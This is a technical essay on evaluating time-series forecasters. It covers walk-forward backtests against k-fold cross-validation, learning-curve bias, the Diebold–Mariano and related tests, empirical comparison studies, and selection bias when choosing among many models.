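With almost no assumptions, a backtest's average error estimates the average expected loss of the forecasts it scored. Let $R_t$ be the expected loss of forecast $t$ given everything known at its origin. Li points out that the differences between the actual losses and $R_t$ form a martingale difference sequence, so standard concentration results apply even if the process drifts. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, the average of 500 losses is within 0.061 of the average of the 500 values of $R_t$ with probability at least 95%.

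So the backtest is a good estimate of the ten models' average risk on the days they forecast. Using it to estimate the deployment error also requires assumptions about how the error changes from smaller training sets to the full sample and from past days to future ones.

### The cost of smaller training sets

The ten models train on 500, 550, and so on up to 950 rows, and the deployed model trains on 1,000. If the process is stationary and the gaps are wide enough to prevent leakage, the expected backtest error is the average of the learning curve $L(n)$ at those ten sizes. Li notes that if the learning curve is falling, this average lies between $L(950)$ and $L(500)$, so it is above $L(1000)$.

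The linear-regression formula for the bias of k-fold can also be used to estimate the backtest's bias. With $p=100$ features and $\sigma^2=1$, the backtest's ten expected errors fall from 1.251 to 1.118 and average 1.170. The deployed model's expected error is 1.111, so the backtest overstates it by 5.3%, compared with 2.9% for 5-fold cross-validation on the same data. With five features, the backtest overstates the error by 0.2%.

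As with k-fold, the bias is larger for larger models, so it can change which model scores best. Suppose a model that uses only five of the 100 features has a noise variance of 1.13 instead of 1, because the other 95 carry some information. When trained on 1,000 rows, the small model has an expected error of 1.136 and the large model 1.111, so the analyst should deploy the large one. In the backtest, the expected errors are 1.138 and 1.170, so the small model scores better, and more test data would make the analyst more confident in the wrong choice.

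Li recommends plotting each block's error against its training size, since the curve suggests what the error would be at the full sample size. But in an expanding window, training size grows with the date, so the error could also fall because the series became calmer. An analyst can separate these effects by training models on the last 300, 600 and 900 rows before the same origin and testing them all on the same block.

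The bias disappears if the analyst backtests with a rolling window of 500 rows and deploys a model trained on the latest 500. Under drift, the bias could be positive or negative. In the shifted-mean series, the expanding window's average backtest error was too low because most of the test days came before the break.

### Li's limit on validation schemes

Starting with a longer first window reduces the learning-curve bias but leaves fewer days to test on. Li proves that every chronological scheme faces this tradeoff. Let $\alpha$ be the smallest share of the sample that any of the models trains on, and $\beta$ the share of the sample that appears in at least one test set. If all training rows come before the test rows, then

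$$\alpha+\beta\le 1.$$

The proof looks only at the earliest test row. Call it $p$, and let the sample have $T$ rows.

1. All the test rows lie between $p$ and $T$, so there are at most $T-p+1$ of them. Hence $\beta T\le T-p+1$.
2. The model that forecasts row $p$ can train only on the $p-1$ rows before it. The smallest training set is no larger than this one, so $\alpha T\le p-1$.
3. Adding the two inequalities gives $\alpha T+\beta T\le T$.

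The limit does not depend on the data, the model or the loss. The backtest in the example has $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.5$, so it is exactly at the limit. A label horizon of $H$ days lowers the limit to $1-H/T$, or 0.98 with 20-day labels.

A single hold-out on the last 500 rows also has $\alpha=\beta=0.5$. The walk-forward backtest is better in a way that $\alpha$ misses, because only its first model trains on as few as 500 rows. For $m$ test blocks of equal length, Li shows that the average training share is at most

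$$1-\frac{m+1}{2m}\,\beta,$$

and that an expanding window reaches this maximum. With ten blocks it is $1-0.55\times0.5=0.725$, or 725 rows on average. The hold-out has $m=1$ and an average of 0.5. Refitting every day would raise the average only to about 0.75, so ten fits capture most of the gain.

The only way past the limit is to train on the future. Let $\Lambda$ be the largest share of the sample that any model uses as training data from after its earliest test row. Take a model that forecasts row $p$. It trains on at least $\alpha T$ rows, and at most $p-1$ of them come before $p$, so at least $\alpha T-(p-1)$ come after it. Since $p-1\le(1-\beta)T$, this gives

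$$\alpha+\beta\le 1+\Lambda.$$

Contiguous 5-fold cross-validation trains on 80% of the sample and tests on all of it, so $\Lambda$ must be at least 0.8. It is exactly 0.8, because the model tested on the first 200 rows trains on the 800 that follow. K-fold therefore uses no more future data than its coverage requires. Whether the future data does any harm depends on drift and on how close the future rows are to the test rows, as the leakage bound describes.

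The table shows the tradeoff for the regression with 100 features, refitted every 50 rows. The standard error includes only the noise in the test errors and treats them as independent.

| First window | Rows tested | Average training rows | Bias | Standard error | Root mean squared error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 200 | 875 | 0.019 | 0.113 | 0.115 |
| 500 | 500 | 725 | 0.058 | 0.074 | 0.094 |
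| 200 | 800 | 575 | 0.195 | 0.066 | 0.206 |

Of the three starting points, 500 is the best here. For the five-feature model, the bias is below 0.01 in every row, so the earliest start is best. The right split therefore depends on the model, which is awkward when the backtest is meant to compare models. Clark and McCracken (2010), in *Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability*, found little guidance in the literature on choosing the split, and published ratios of test to training observations ranged from 0.05 to 10.

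### How many independent days is a test period worth?

The standard errors in the table are too small for most real series, because losses on neighbouring days are correlated. If the losses are stationary with variance $\sigma_\ell^2$ and autocorrelation $\rho(d)$ at lag $d$, the variance of an average over $N$ consecutive test days is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar\ell)\approx\frac{\sigma_\ell^2}{N}\Big(1+2\sum_{d\ge1}\rho(d)\Big).$$

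The product of $\sigma_\ell^2$ and the bracket is the long-run variance. If the autocorrelation is 0.5 at lag 1 and halves with each further day, the autocorrelations sum to 1 and the bracket is 3. The variance of the average is then three times what it would be for independent losses, so 250 test days, about a year of trading, give about as precise an average as 83 independent ones. If the loss is squared error and the forecast errors are normal with variance 1, the standard error rises from 0.089 to 0.155. A measured error of 1.00 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.70 to 1.30.

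Squared errors can be correlated even when the forecast errors are not, because volatility clusters. Long horizons add more correlation because their labels overlap. For daily forecasts of a 20-day return, if the daily returns are independent and normal and the model has no skill, the bracket is 13.35, so the average squared error over 250 daily forecasts is about as precise as the average over 19 independent ones.

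Some series have no finite long-run variance. Safari and colleagues found that the autocorrelation of the size of daily market moves decays roughly as $d^{-0.45}$ at lag $d$, and the sum of such terms grows without limit. For losses that behave this way, the standard error shrinks like $N^{-0.225}$ instead of $N^{-0.5}$, so a test period four times as long reduces it by 27%, compared with 50% for independent losses.

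Staněk proposes using training errors to reduce the noise in an error estimate from a short test period. Suppose a model is trained on the first 16 of 20 rows and tested on the last four. If those four rows happen to be unusually noisy, a second model trained on rows 5 to 20 will also fit them badly, so its training errors on them will reflect that noise. The method subtracts a multiple of these errors from the test error and adds back the same multiple of the first model's training errors on rows 13 to 16, the last four in its own window. In a stationary series the two sets of training errors have the same expected value, so the correction reduces noise without adding bias. In simulations with a simple autoregression, it lowered the variance of the error estimate by about 60% when a third of the sample was used for testing, and by about 90% when a tenth was. If the series drifts, the correction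 can add bias, because rows 13 to 16 may differ systematically from rows 17 to 20.

### Comparing two forecasters

Analysts usually want to know which of two forecasters is better, and some of the noise cancels when they compare the two on the same data. In *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, Diebold (2012) gives the example of two inflation forecasts, one from a survey and one from bond prices, with mean squared errors of 1.80 and 1.92. Even if the two were equally accurate on average, one would almost always have the lower error in a given sample, so the gap could be luck.

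The Diebold–Mariano test, published in 1995, works with the difference between the two losses on each day, $d_t=\ell_{1,t}-\ell_{2,t}$. The statistic is the average difference divided by its standard error,

$$\mathrm{DM}=\frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat\sigma^2_{\mathrm{LR}}/N}},$$

where $\hat\sigma^2_{\mathrm{LR}}$ is an estimate of the long-run variance of $d_t$. If the two forecasters are equally accurate on average, the statistic approximately follows a standard normal distribution in large samples, and a value beyond $\pm1.96$ is significant at the 5% level.

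Suppose 250 daily forecasts have an average loss difference of 0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Treating the days as independent gives a test statistic of 2.53, but correcting for the autocorrelation in the earlier example lowers it to 1.46, which is too low to be convincing. *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (2026) describes positive autocorrelation in loss differences as typical of macroeconomic studies, so this correction matters in practice.

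The test needs only one assumption, that the mean, variance and autocovariances of $d_t$ stay constant over time. Diebold argues that this is more plausible for the difference than for either loss alone. If a turbulent month adds the same amount to both losses, that amount cancels in the difference. An analyst can also examine the assumption by plotting $d_t$ and testing it for trends and breaks. Because the test uses only the losses, it works just as well for forecasts from surveys, expert judgement or a vendor's secret model.

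Estimating the long-run variance is the hard part. *ForeComp* (2026), a software package for these tests, offers many versions that differ in how they weight the autocorrelations, how many lags they use and which critical values they apply. These choices affect how reliable the test is in small samples. When Staněk simulated two forecasters with equal expected losses, the ordinary test at the 5% level wrongly declared a difference 12.2% of the time with 10 test points, 7.0% with 50 and 5.9% with 100.

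A common correction by Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold shrinks the statistic. For forecasts $h$ steps ahead, *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026), a comparison of inflation forecasts, gives the factor as

$$\sqrt{\frac{N+1-2h+h(h-1)/N}{N}}.$$

The factor is 0.94 for 204 monthly forecasts made a year ahead and 0.52 for 24 such forecasts. With only 24, a raw statistic has to reach about 4 to be as strong evidence as a statistic of 2 in a long sample.

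A nonsignificant difference doesn't show that two forecasters are equally good. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026) compared two kinds of recurrent network with a naive forecast of the S&P 500 that repeats the last value. Over 966 test days, the test statistics were 1.35 and 1.15, both in favour of the naive forecast and neither significant. The paper concludes that the test period was too short to show a meaningful difference in either direction, though it lasted almost four years.

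### What changes when the models are re-estimated

A backtest's forecasts come from models with estimated parameters, which change at every refit. West (1996), in *Asymptotic Inference about Predictive Ability*, worked out how this affects the uncertainty of the average error. West's analysis concerns how accurate the models would be with their true parameters, meaning the values that the estimates approach with unlimited data.

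Clark and McCracken write the resulting variance as the sum of three terms: the long-run variance of the losses, a term from the estimation error in the parameters, and a term from the correlation between that error and the losses. The window scheme determines the weights of the last two. If there are as many test rows as there are in the first window, the estimation-error term has a weight of 1 for a model fitted only once, 0.67 for a rolling window and 0.61 for an expanding one.

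These extra terms vanish if the test period is short relative to the training data, or if the analyst uses squared error both to fit and to compare two models and neither model is a special case of the other. In either case, the ordinary Diebold–Mariano statistic is correct without adjustment.

The proviso rules out the most common comparison in finance, a random walk against a learned model that includes it as a special case. If the extra features are useless, their true coefficients are zero and the two models make identical forecasts. The loss difference at the true parameters is then zero every day, so it has no variance and the usual normal approximation fails. Clark and McCracken get suitable critical values from a bootstrap, which simulates many samples in which the smaller model is true.

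Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, propose a simple adjustment to the same comparison. A fitted model with five useless features and 500 training rows has an expected squared error about 1% above the random walk's, only because it has to estimate five coefficients whose true value is zero. The adjustment subtracts this expected penalty, which is the average squared gap between the two forecasts, from the larger model's error, so that the test fairly measures whether the features contain any information. If an analyst deploys the larger model, its forecasts still include the extra error.

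Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, test forecasts as the models actually made them, including estimation error, which matters to someone deploying a model. The training window has a fixed maximum length as the number of forecasts grows, so the estimation error does not vanish. They compare forecasting methods, each consisting of a model, a way of fitting it and a window length. A simple model with the wrong form can therefore beat a correct one with many poorly estimated parameters. The test allows nested models and a process that changes over time, but it excludes unit roots, such as a random walk in the losses.

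However, the theory covers rolling windows but not expanding ones, as Giacomini and White state in the 2003 working version of their paper. With an expanding window, the loss difference shifts gradually as the parameter estimates settle down. Diebold thinks this shift may often be small enough for the ordinary test to remain approximately valid.

Giacomini and White also test whether information available at the origin predicts which method will do better next. The analyst regresses the loss difference on, for example, its own previous value or a recession indicator. If the regression predicts the loss difference, the analyst can use its forecasts to switch between the two methods. In simulations on monthly data, the test detected an autocorrelation of 0.15 to 0.20 in the loss differences more than half the time.

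Diebold objects to using backtests to decide which model is closer to the truth, because holding back test data wastes information and full-sample criteria that penalise extra parameters work better. He sees backtests as mainly useful for learning when and why a model did well in the past. Staněk replies that full-sample methods don't measure how well a method forecasts after training on a limited window, which is what Giacomini and White want to know. Such criteria are also hard to apply to neural networks, because parameter count is a poor measure of their flexibility. There is therefore good reason to run a backtest when choosing a forecaster to deploy, though perhaps not when testing an economic theory.

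### Few folds and few informative days

All of these methods need many test observations, and a backtest can have fewer than it seems. *From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure* (2026) backtested a strategy that bets on the price gap between PepsiCo and Coca-Cola shares. It optimised the trading thresholds on two years of data, traded for one year, and repeated this three times.

| Fold | Trades | Profit | Sharpe ratio |
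|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | $13,794 | 2.14 |
| 2 | 1 | −$391 | −0.07 |
| 3 | 1 | −$2,796 | −0.50 |

The total profit is positive, but all of it comes from the first fold. If we treat the three Sharpe ratios as independent draws from a normal distribution, their average is 0.52 and the 95% interval runs from about −3.0 to 4.0, which includes both very bad and very good strategies. Daily returns would give more data points, but two of the three years contain only one trade each.

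Forecasts of rare events have the same problem even with hundreds of test days, because the sample size that matters is the number of events. Suppose two forecasters each give a daily limit that losses should exceed on only one day in a thousand. Over 250 days, probably neither limit will be exceeded, and on a day without a breach the tighter limit scores better. Its advantage is small but steady, so the estimated variance of the score difference is tiny and the Diebold–Mariano statistic is large. *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) proves that the test then favors the tighter forecaster with probability at least $(1-p)^T$, where $p$ is the chance of a breach and $T$ the number of days, even when that forecaster is not better. Here that bound is $0.999^{250}\approx0.78$.

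A regime change inside the test period breaks the assumption that the loss difference has a constant mean. In the shifted-mean series, the average gap of 0.43 between the expanding and the rolling window doesn't match the gap in any of the five blocks, so its standard error measures sampling noise around an average that is of little use.

### Neural networks against a random walk in convertible bonds

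*Cross-Bond Panel Learning for Next-Day Price Forecasting of Chinese Convertible Bonds* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) illustrates these problems together. The researchers tried to forecast the next day's closing price of 100 convertible bonds, which holders can exchange for shares. They trained a small and a large neural network on recent prices, averaged five training runs of each, and compared them with a random walk, which repeats today's price. The backtest had three consecutive half-year test periods and an expanding training set.

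The measure of skill is the out-of-sample $R^2$, here the fraction by which a network's squared error is lower than the random walk's. The values in brackets are p-values, each the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the network and the random walk were equally accurate.

| Test period | Trading days | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2024 | 124 | +0.0045 (0.41) | +0.0048 (0.32) |
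| First half of 2025 | 116 | −0.0035 (0.61) | −0.0042 (0.64) |
| Second half of 2025 | 125 | −0.0078 (0.21) | −0.0238 (0.07) |
| All three | 365 | −0.0035 (0.37) | −0.0116 (0.12) |

The largest gain in the table is about half a percent, in the first period, and it is not distinguishable from zero. Both networks did worse than the random walk in each of the next two periods, although they had more training data by then. A backtest that ended at the end of 2024 would have been positive for both networks.

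The three test periods contain 29,350 forecasts. Because bonds move together, Zhong and colleagues averaged the loss difference over all bonds on each date and then tested the resulting daily series, allowing for autocorrelation over five days. They checked the results with a bootstrap that resampled blocks of ten whole days. The bootstrap reused the stored forecasts without retraining the networks, so its intervals leave out the variation that retraining would add.

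In a separate test with one training period and 367 test days, a smaller gap was statistically significant while a larger one was not. A forecast that adds each bond's average past change to today's price had an $R^2$ of −0.0027 and a p-value below 0.001. The small network's $R^2$ was lower, at −0.0035, but its p-value was 0.45. Adding the average past change adjusts the forecast only slightly, and it did slightly but consistently worse than the random walk, while the network's results varied widely from day to day. Five volatile bonds accounted for 74% of the extra squared error among the bonds where the network did worse than the random walk.

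For the same 367 days, the intervals also give one-sided 95% upper bounds on $R^2$ of 0.0045 for the small network and 0.0022 for the large one. These bounds are more informative than the p-values alone because they rule out a large gain but not a very small one.

Confirming a gain as small as the large network's 0.0048 would take a much longer test. The bootstrap interval for that gain in the second half of 2024 runs from −0.0035 to 0.0127, which implies a standard error of about 0.004. To detect a true gain of 0.0048 with 80% probability, the standard error would have to be about 0.0017, which takes roughly six times as many days, or three years of trading. This estimate assumes the market stays the same throughout, but the random walk's root mean squared error rose from 2.0 yuan in the first two test periods to 3.0 in the last.

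## Which method came closest to the error later observed?

A backtest with three test periods can't show whether backtests in general estimate error better than k-fold. To find out, several research groups have run the competing methods on many series and checked each estimate against the error that followed. Most of these experiments use the same design:

1. Cut a series so that the last 20 or 30% of the observations stand in for the future. Call the earlier part the sample.
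2. Estimate a model's error from the sample alone, with each method under comparison.
3. Train the model on the whole sample and measure its error on the later part.
4. Subtract this observed error from each estimate.
5. Repeat for many series and compare the gaps.

The observed error is a noisy measurement of the deployment error, so even a perfect method would leave a gap between its estimate and the observed error. Suppose a stationary series has 10,000 rows with independent errors, and the cut comes after row 8,000. The variance of an average over $N$ rows is proportional to $1/N$, so the error observed on the last 2,000 rows has four times the variance of a k-fold estimate that tests all 8,000 earlier rows. Even if the analyst knew the deployment error exactly, four fifths of the squared gap would remain on average.

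Bergmeir and Benítez (2012), in *On the use of cross-validation for time series predictor evaluation*, compared six procedures, some using cross-validation and others testing on the last part of the series, with four regression methods on artificial and real data. They found that dependence between rows did no practical harm and that cross-validation selected models more robustly. They recommended contiguous folds as the standard. Bergmeir, Costantini and Benítez, in *On the usefulness of cross-validation for directional forecast evaluation*, also favoured contiguous folds when forecasts are scored on whether they get the direction of change right.

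Cerqueira and colleagues criticised these studies too for using a single hold-out and relying on stationary, mostly artificial series, which lack the kind of change that k-fold handles worst.

### Real series, stationary and not

Cerqueira and colleagues collected 62 real series of up to 3,000 observations each, including water consumption in Porto, air quality in an Italian city, river flows and share prices. They cut each series at 70% and compared 11 methods:

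- shuffled and contiguous 10-fold, each with and without deleting the training rows next to the test rows;
- a single hold-out on the last 30% of the sample;
- a repeated hold-out, which picks ten random origins, trains on the 60% of the sample before each one and tests on the 10% after it;
- five walk-forward backtests, with expanding or rolling windows, in ten blocks or one observation at a time, and in one case with a gap.

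The forecaster was a rule-based regression on lagged values. Two other learners, the lasso (a linear regression that drops weak features) and a random forest, led to similar conclusions. For each series, the researchers ranked the methods by the absolute gap between estimated and observed error, then averaged the ranks.

Over all 62 series, repeated and single hold-out had the best average ranks, and contiguous folds did best among the k-fold versions. A statistical test classified 31 of the series as stationary and 31 as nonstationary. On the stationary series, shuffled 10-fold ranked first and repeated hold-out second. On the nonstationary series, the two hold-out methods ranked best and shuffled 10-fold was among the worst.

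K-fold tended to understate the error, while the hold-outs and backtests tended to overstate it. A backtest in ten blocks overstates the error because its first model trains on a tenth of the sample and its average model on half. The repeated hold-out always trains on 60% of the sample and tests only on data from the last 40%. It therefore avoids both the tiny early training sets and the oldest test data, which may be why it did so well. Cerqueira and colleagues cite a study of Twitter messages by Mozetič and others that found errors in the same directions. In that study, the best k-fold version and the best chronological method did not differ significantly, but shuffled folds were significantly worse than contiguous ones.

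*A Comparative Study of Performance Estimation Methods for Time Series Forecasting*, an earlier version of the comparison by Cerqueira, Torgo and colleagues, also found chronological tests most accurate on real data, using 53 series. Its result for stationary series held up less well when the team enlarged the collection to 174 series. *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting* (Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares, 2021) reports that shuffled k-fold was the worst method overall on the larger collection. Contiguous folds usually overstated the error there, while shuffled folds still understated it. The advice changed to contiguous folds for stationary series and the repeated hold-out for the rest.

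Such a reversal isn't surprising with 31 series. If 11 methods were equally good and their ranks random, the difference between two methods' average ranks over 31 series would have a standard error of 0.84. A gap of less than about 1.7 ranks is therefore weak evidence that one method is better. The series also overlap in what they measure. Thirteen of the 62 are air-quality and weather readings from one city over the same hours, and ten are aerospace shares over the same four years.

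The researchers took differences of any series with a trend before testing whether it was stationary. Nine of the ten aerospace share prices count as stationary as a result, so the label may not describe the original prices.

### Autoregressions that drift

The amount of drift in a real series is unknown, so Schnaubelt simulated series from autoregressions on one to five lags whose parameters change slowly over time. Each process had 1,000 series of 10,000 observations, split at the 80% mark. The models were a linear regression, a random forest and a small neural network, all with five lags as features. The study compared eight validation methods, using ten splits for those with more than one. The backtests first trained on 40% of the sample.

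Error here is the share of the target's variance that the forecasts leave unexplained. The table gives the root mean squared gap between estimated and observed error for the linear regression, in percentage points. "All later data" is the walk-forward variant whose test sets run to the end of the sample.

| What changes over time | Shuffled 10-fold | Contiguous 10-fold | Expanding window | All later data | Hold-out, last 10% |
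|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Noise variance falls by 99% | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| Coefficients go up and down in cycles | 5.3 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 7.0 |
| Coefficients shrink by 10% | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Coefficients wander at random | 16.1 | 15.0 | 12.6 | 10.9 | 9.7 |
| Mean jumps | 16.1 | 10.6 | 10.5 | 12.4 | 10.4 |

K-fold came closest when nothing changed, almost entirely because it tests more rows. By the calculation above, the squared gap should be proportional to $1/2{,}000 + 1/N$, where $N$ is the number of rows a method tests. Relative to shuffled 10-fold, the predicted squared gap is 2.8 times as large for a hold-out on the last 10%, 1.47 times for one on the last 30%, and 1.13 times for the expanding window. The measured ratios are 2.8, 1.48 and 1.13.

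K-fold also came closest when the coefficients moved in cycles, because the past then contains examples of what comes next. When the coefficients drifted in one direction or wandered, the chronological methods were closer. Jumps in the mean made estimates from shuffled folds far less accurate than those from contiguous folds. Results were similar for the random forest and the neural network.

K-fold does well in the noise variance row largely because the error is divided by the variance of the target, which cancels most of the change in the noise. The mean squared error from the same k-fold run would have been far too high.

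### Bias and variance

Schnaubelt splits the squared gap into a bias (the average gap) and a variance (how much the gap varies from series to series). A negative bias means the method understates the error. In the table below, the spread is the square root of the variance, again in percentage points for the linear regression.

| | Shuffled 10-fold | Contiguous 10-fold | Expanding window | All later data | Hold-out, last 10% |
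|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficients shrink: bias | −3.2 | −3.0 | −1.8 | −1.5 | −0.8 |
| Coefficients shrink: spread | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Coefficients wander: bias | −3.3 | −0.3 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| Coefficients wander: spread | 15.8 | 15.0 | 12.6 | 10.9 | 9.7 |

When coefficients shrink, every method is too optimistic because the series becomes harder to predict. A simple example reproduces this pattern. Suppose each value is $\varphi$ times the previous one plus noise, and $\varphi$ starts at 0.6 and falls steadily by 10% over the whole series. The best forecast then explains a share $\varphi^2$ of the variance. This share averages 33.2% over the sample but only 29.8% over the period after it, so k-fold is about 3.4 points too optimistic. The expanding window tests only the last 60% of the sample, where the average is 32.1%, so it is 2.3 points too optimistic. A hold-out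 on the last tenth of the sample, where the average is 30.7%, is 0.9 points too optimistic.

Training on old data matters very little in this example. A model fitted to the whole sample uses a coefficient of about 0.576 when the right one has become 0.546, which adds $0.03^2$, or 0.1 points, to the error. Shuffled and contiguous folds therefore have nearly the same bias. K-fold underestimates the error here because it tests on dates when the series was easier to predict.

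When the coefficients wander, the bias is small for every method except shuffled k-fold, and nearly all of the gap between the estimated error and the error later observed is spread. Much of that spread comes from changes after the cut, which no method can account for. Hold-outs and backtests do better because they give more weight to the latest coefficients.

A small bias is valuable for estimating how large the error will be. Schnaubelt notes that if the goal is only to choose a model, a large bias does no harm when it is the same for every candidate, and low variance matters more.

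### How much drift it takes

Schnaubelt also varied how fast the coefficients shrink. With almost no decay, all the methods except the hold-out did about equally well. At a decay of about 6% or more over the series, the backtests clearly beat k-fold, and above 18% the hold-out on the last tenth did best.

The figures for a 10% decay roughly predict the second threshold. At that decay, the hold-out has 4.9 squared points more variance than the backtest that tests on all later data, but only 1.5 squared points less squared bias. Bias grows almost in proportion to the decay, so squared bias is 3.2 times as large at 18%, where the hold-out's reduction in squared bias about equals its added variance.

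The thresholds don't carry over to other tasks. When the model had to predict only whether the next value would be higher or lower, k-fold remained competitive until a decay of about 15%. Predicting direction depends less on the exact coefficients, so drift affects the score less.

Sample size matters for a similar reason. With the decay fixed at 10% over the whole series, Schnaubelt varied the length from 250 to 50,000 observations. Below about 2,000, k-fold and especially contiguous k-fold ranked highest. At the largest sizes, the hold-out did. More data reduce the noise in an estimate but not the bias from testing on old data, so the most recent test period eventually gives the closest estimate even though it is the smallest. This assumes that a longer series contains the same total drift, as when one samples the same ten years hourly instead of daily.

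Cerqueira and colleagues varied the length of their artificial series from 100 to 3,000 observations and saw no noticeable effect. The two results are compatible because those series were stationary. Without drift, longer series reduce every method's noise at about the same rate, so the ranking stays the same.

### Share prices

Schnaubelt tested the methods on real data, the daily returns of S&P 500 companies from January 1990 to October 2015. Each of 1,000 repetitions drew 250 companies and a stretch of 1,240 trading days. The first 240 days were used only to compute the features, which were each stock's returns over periods of 1 to 240 days. The model then predicted whether a stock would beat the day's median return, and the error was the share of wrong predictions. The table gives the results for the random forest in percentage points.

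| Method | Bias | Spread | Typical gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled 10-fold | −0.89 | 0.54 | 1.04 |
| Contiguous 10-fold | −0.41 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Hold-out, last 10% | −0.19 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Expanding window | −0.27 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| All later data | −0.17 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

All the methods understate the error. The spreads are similar, so the differences come mostly from bias, as with the shrinking coefficients. Shuffled folds also put other companies' results for the same day into the training data, a problem the artificial series don't have. A flexible model can learn from those results which kinds of share did well that day. That would explain why shuffling adds more bias for the random forest than for the linear model, whose bias was −0.50 with shuffled folds and −0.30 with contiguous ones.

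Schnaubelt describes the difference between k-fold and chronological methods as on the order of 10% of the error estimate, but the differences in the table are smaller. The largest is 0.51 percentage points, between shuffled 10-fold and the test on all later data, and for the other two models the largest is below 0.2. Models for this task are typically right about 54% of the time, so 0.51 points is about 1% of their error of about 46%. But it is about an eighth of the four points by which such a model beats a coin toss, and a trader's profit depends on that margin.

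The 1,000 repetitions also provide less evidence than 1,000 independent tests would, because they reuse the same few market periods many times. About 26 years of trading contain only five non-overlapping stretches of 1,240 days.

### Choosing among 50 models

A method can estimate errors badly and still rank models well. If two models have true errors of 1.0 and 1.1, estimates of 0.7 and 0.8 are far off but rank the models correctly, while estimates of 1.06 and 1.04 are closer but rank them in the wrong order.

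In the 2021 study, Cerqueira and colleagues therefore measured how much worse each method's chosen model was than the best one available. They used 3,111 series, mostly daily data from the M4 forecasting competition, each with at least 500 observations. For every series, ten methods each chose one of 50 models, which were versions of 11 learning algorithms with different settings. The researchers retrained the chosen model on the first 70% of the series and compared its error on the rest with the best model's error. The table shows some of the results, where extra error is the median percentage by which the chosen model's error exceeded the best model's.

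| Method | Picked the best model | Extra error, all series | Extra error, series under 1,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding window, ten blocks | 9% | 0.28% | 1.39% |
| Contiguous 10-fold | 10% | 0.29% | 1.34% |
| Shuffled 10-fold | 9% | 0.32% | 1.30% |
| Rolling window, ten blocks | 7% | 0.34% | 1.70% |
| Repeated hold-out | 8% | 0.35% | 1.40% |
| Single hold-out | 7% | 0.58% | 2.25% |

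A random choice would find the best model 2% of the time. The rates of 7 to 10% are low partly because many of the 50 candidates are near-duplicates, such as the same linear model with five penalty settings. Luck also partly determines which model does best on the later data, so even an analyst who knew every candidate's exact expected error would often miss it. The extra error is a better way to judge the methods, and it is about a third of a percent for most of them.

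The single hold-out is the clear exception because its one test period makes its comparisons noisy, and noise matters more than bias when choosing a model. The rolling window does badly on short series because each model trains on a single block, which has fewer than 70 observations when the series has under 1,000.

Some of the smaller differences depend on how one combines results from the test blocks. Cerqueira and colleagues report that dropping the first four results of the expanding-window backtest, whose models have little training data, helps on short series. When they averaged each model's rank over the blocks, dropping those results reduced the extra error from 1.44% to 1.30%. When they averaged the errors instead, the extra error was 1.39% either way.

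They conclude from the small gap between shuffled 10-fold and the best methods that breaking the time order is generally not a problem for model selection. This holds for the task they tested, one-step forecasts from a series' own lagged values, where the argument for k-fold is strongest. It wouldn't apply to the 20-day labels in Li's experiment, where shuffled folds rewarded a model for copying its neighbours' labels. The study grouped the series by length, not stationarity, so we can't tell from it whether shuffled folds lead to good model choices when the process drifts.

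### Why the studies disagree

The results differ mostly because the data differ. K-fold comes closer to the later error on stationary series, and chronological methods come closer when the series changes in one direction or wanders. The early studies also put chronological methods at a disadvantage by relying on a single hold-out. With several forecast origins, these methods come close to k-fold on stationary data, and one sometimes beats it. In the tests by Cerqueira and colleagues, a backtest with a gap did best on the artificial autoregressive series, while the k-fold versions did best on the moving-average series.

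The scoring also differs. An average rank reflects how often one method beats another but not by how much, while a mean squared gap can depend on a few series in which every method was far off. A method that is usually slightly closer but occasionally much worse would score well on average rank and badly on mean squared gap.

All of these designs measure the observed error in a way that may favour some methods. The researchers fit the model once, at the cut, and leave it unchanged for the remaining 20 or 30% of the series, so it becomes more outdated as the process drifts. A single hold-out on the last 30% of the sample tests a model that ages in almost the same way, and so does a backtest that tests each model on all later data. A team that refits its forecaster every week faces a different error. A backtest with weekly refits would probably estimate that error better, but none of these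 studies tested this.

These comparisons also leave out most of the harder cases. The artificial series and nearly all the real ones involve one-step forecasts from a single series, with no overlapping labels, so they provide little evidence of how much purging or an embargo helps. Each series is cut only once, and a method that happened to do well before one change may do badly before another.

The models tested are small and predate today's large forecasting networks. Schnaubelt's neural network has one hidden layer of ten units, and the largest in the 2021 selection study has two hidden layers, with 15 and 5 units. A network trained on thousands of series at once has a different learning curve and can exploit neighbouring rows in different ways, so the thresholds of 6% drift or 2,000 observations may not apply to it. If the network is pretrained, the size of the training window hardly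 matters, and the main risk of testing on an old period is that the pretraining data included it.

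## What happens when a backtest is used to choose among many models?

An analyst can pick a good model by backtest and still get a misleading score for it. When Cerqueira and colleagues chose one of 50 forecasters for each series, the choice usually lost only about a third of a percent in accuracy on later data. But the winning model's backtest score is too favourable, because the analyst picked the model for that score. The problem is worst in trading, where real skill is small and scores are noisy.

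### Why the winner's score is too high

Let $S_i$ be the true performance of strategy $i$ and $\hat S_i$ its backtest estimate, with higher values better. Suppose every estimate is unbiased, so $\mathbb{E}[\hat S_i]=S_i$, and let $w$ be the strategy with the highest estimate. The highest estimate is at least as large as any particular one, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat S_w]=\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i \hat S_i\big]\;\ge\;\max_i \mathbb{E}[\hat S_i]=\max_i S_i\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}[S_w].$$

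The winner's score is therefore too high on average whenever noise can change which strategy wins. This holds even when the strategies aren't independent and the walk-forward backtest has no leak. For forecast errors, where lower is better, the winner's error is too low on average.

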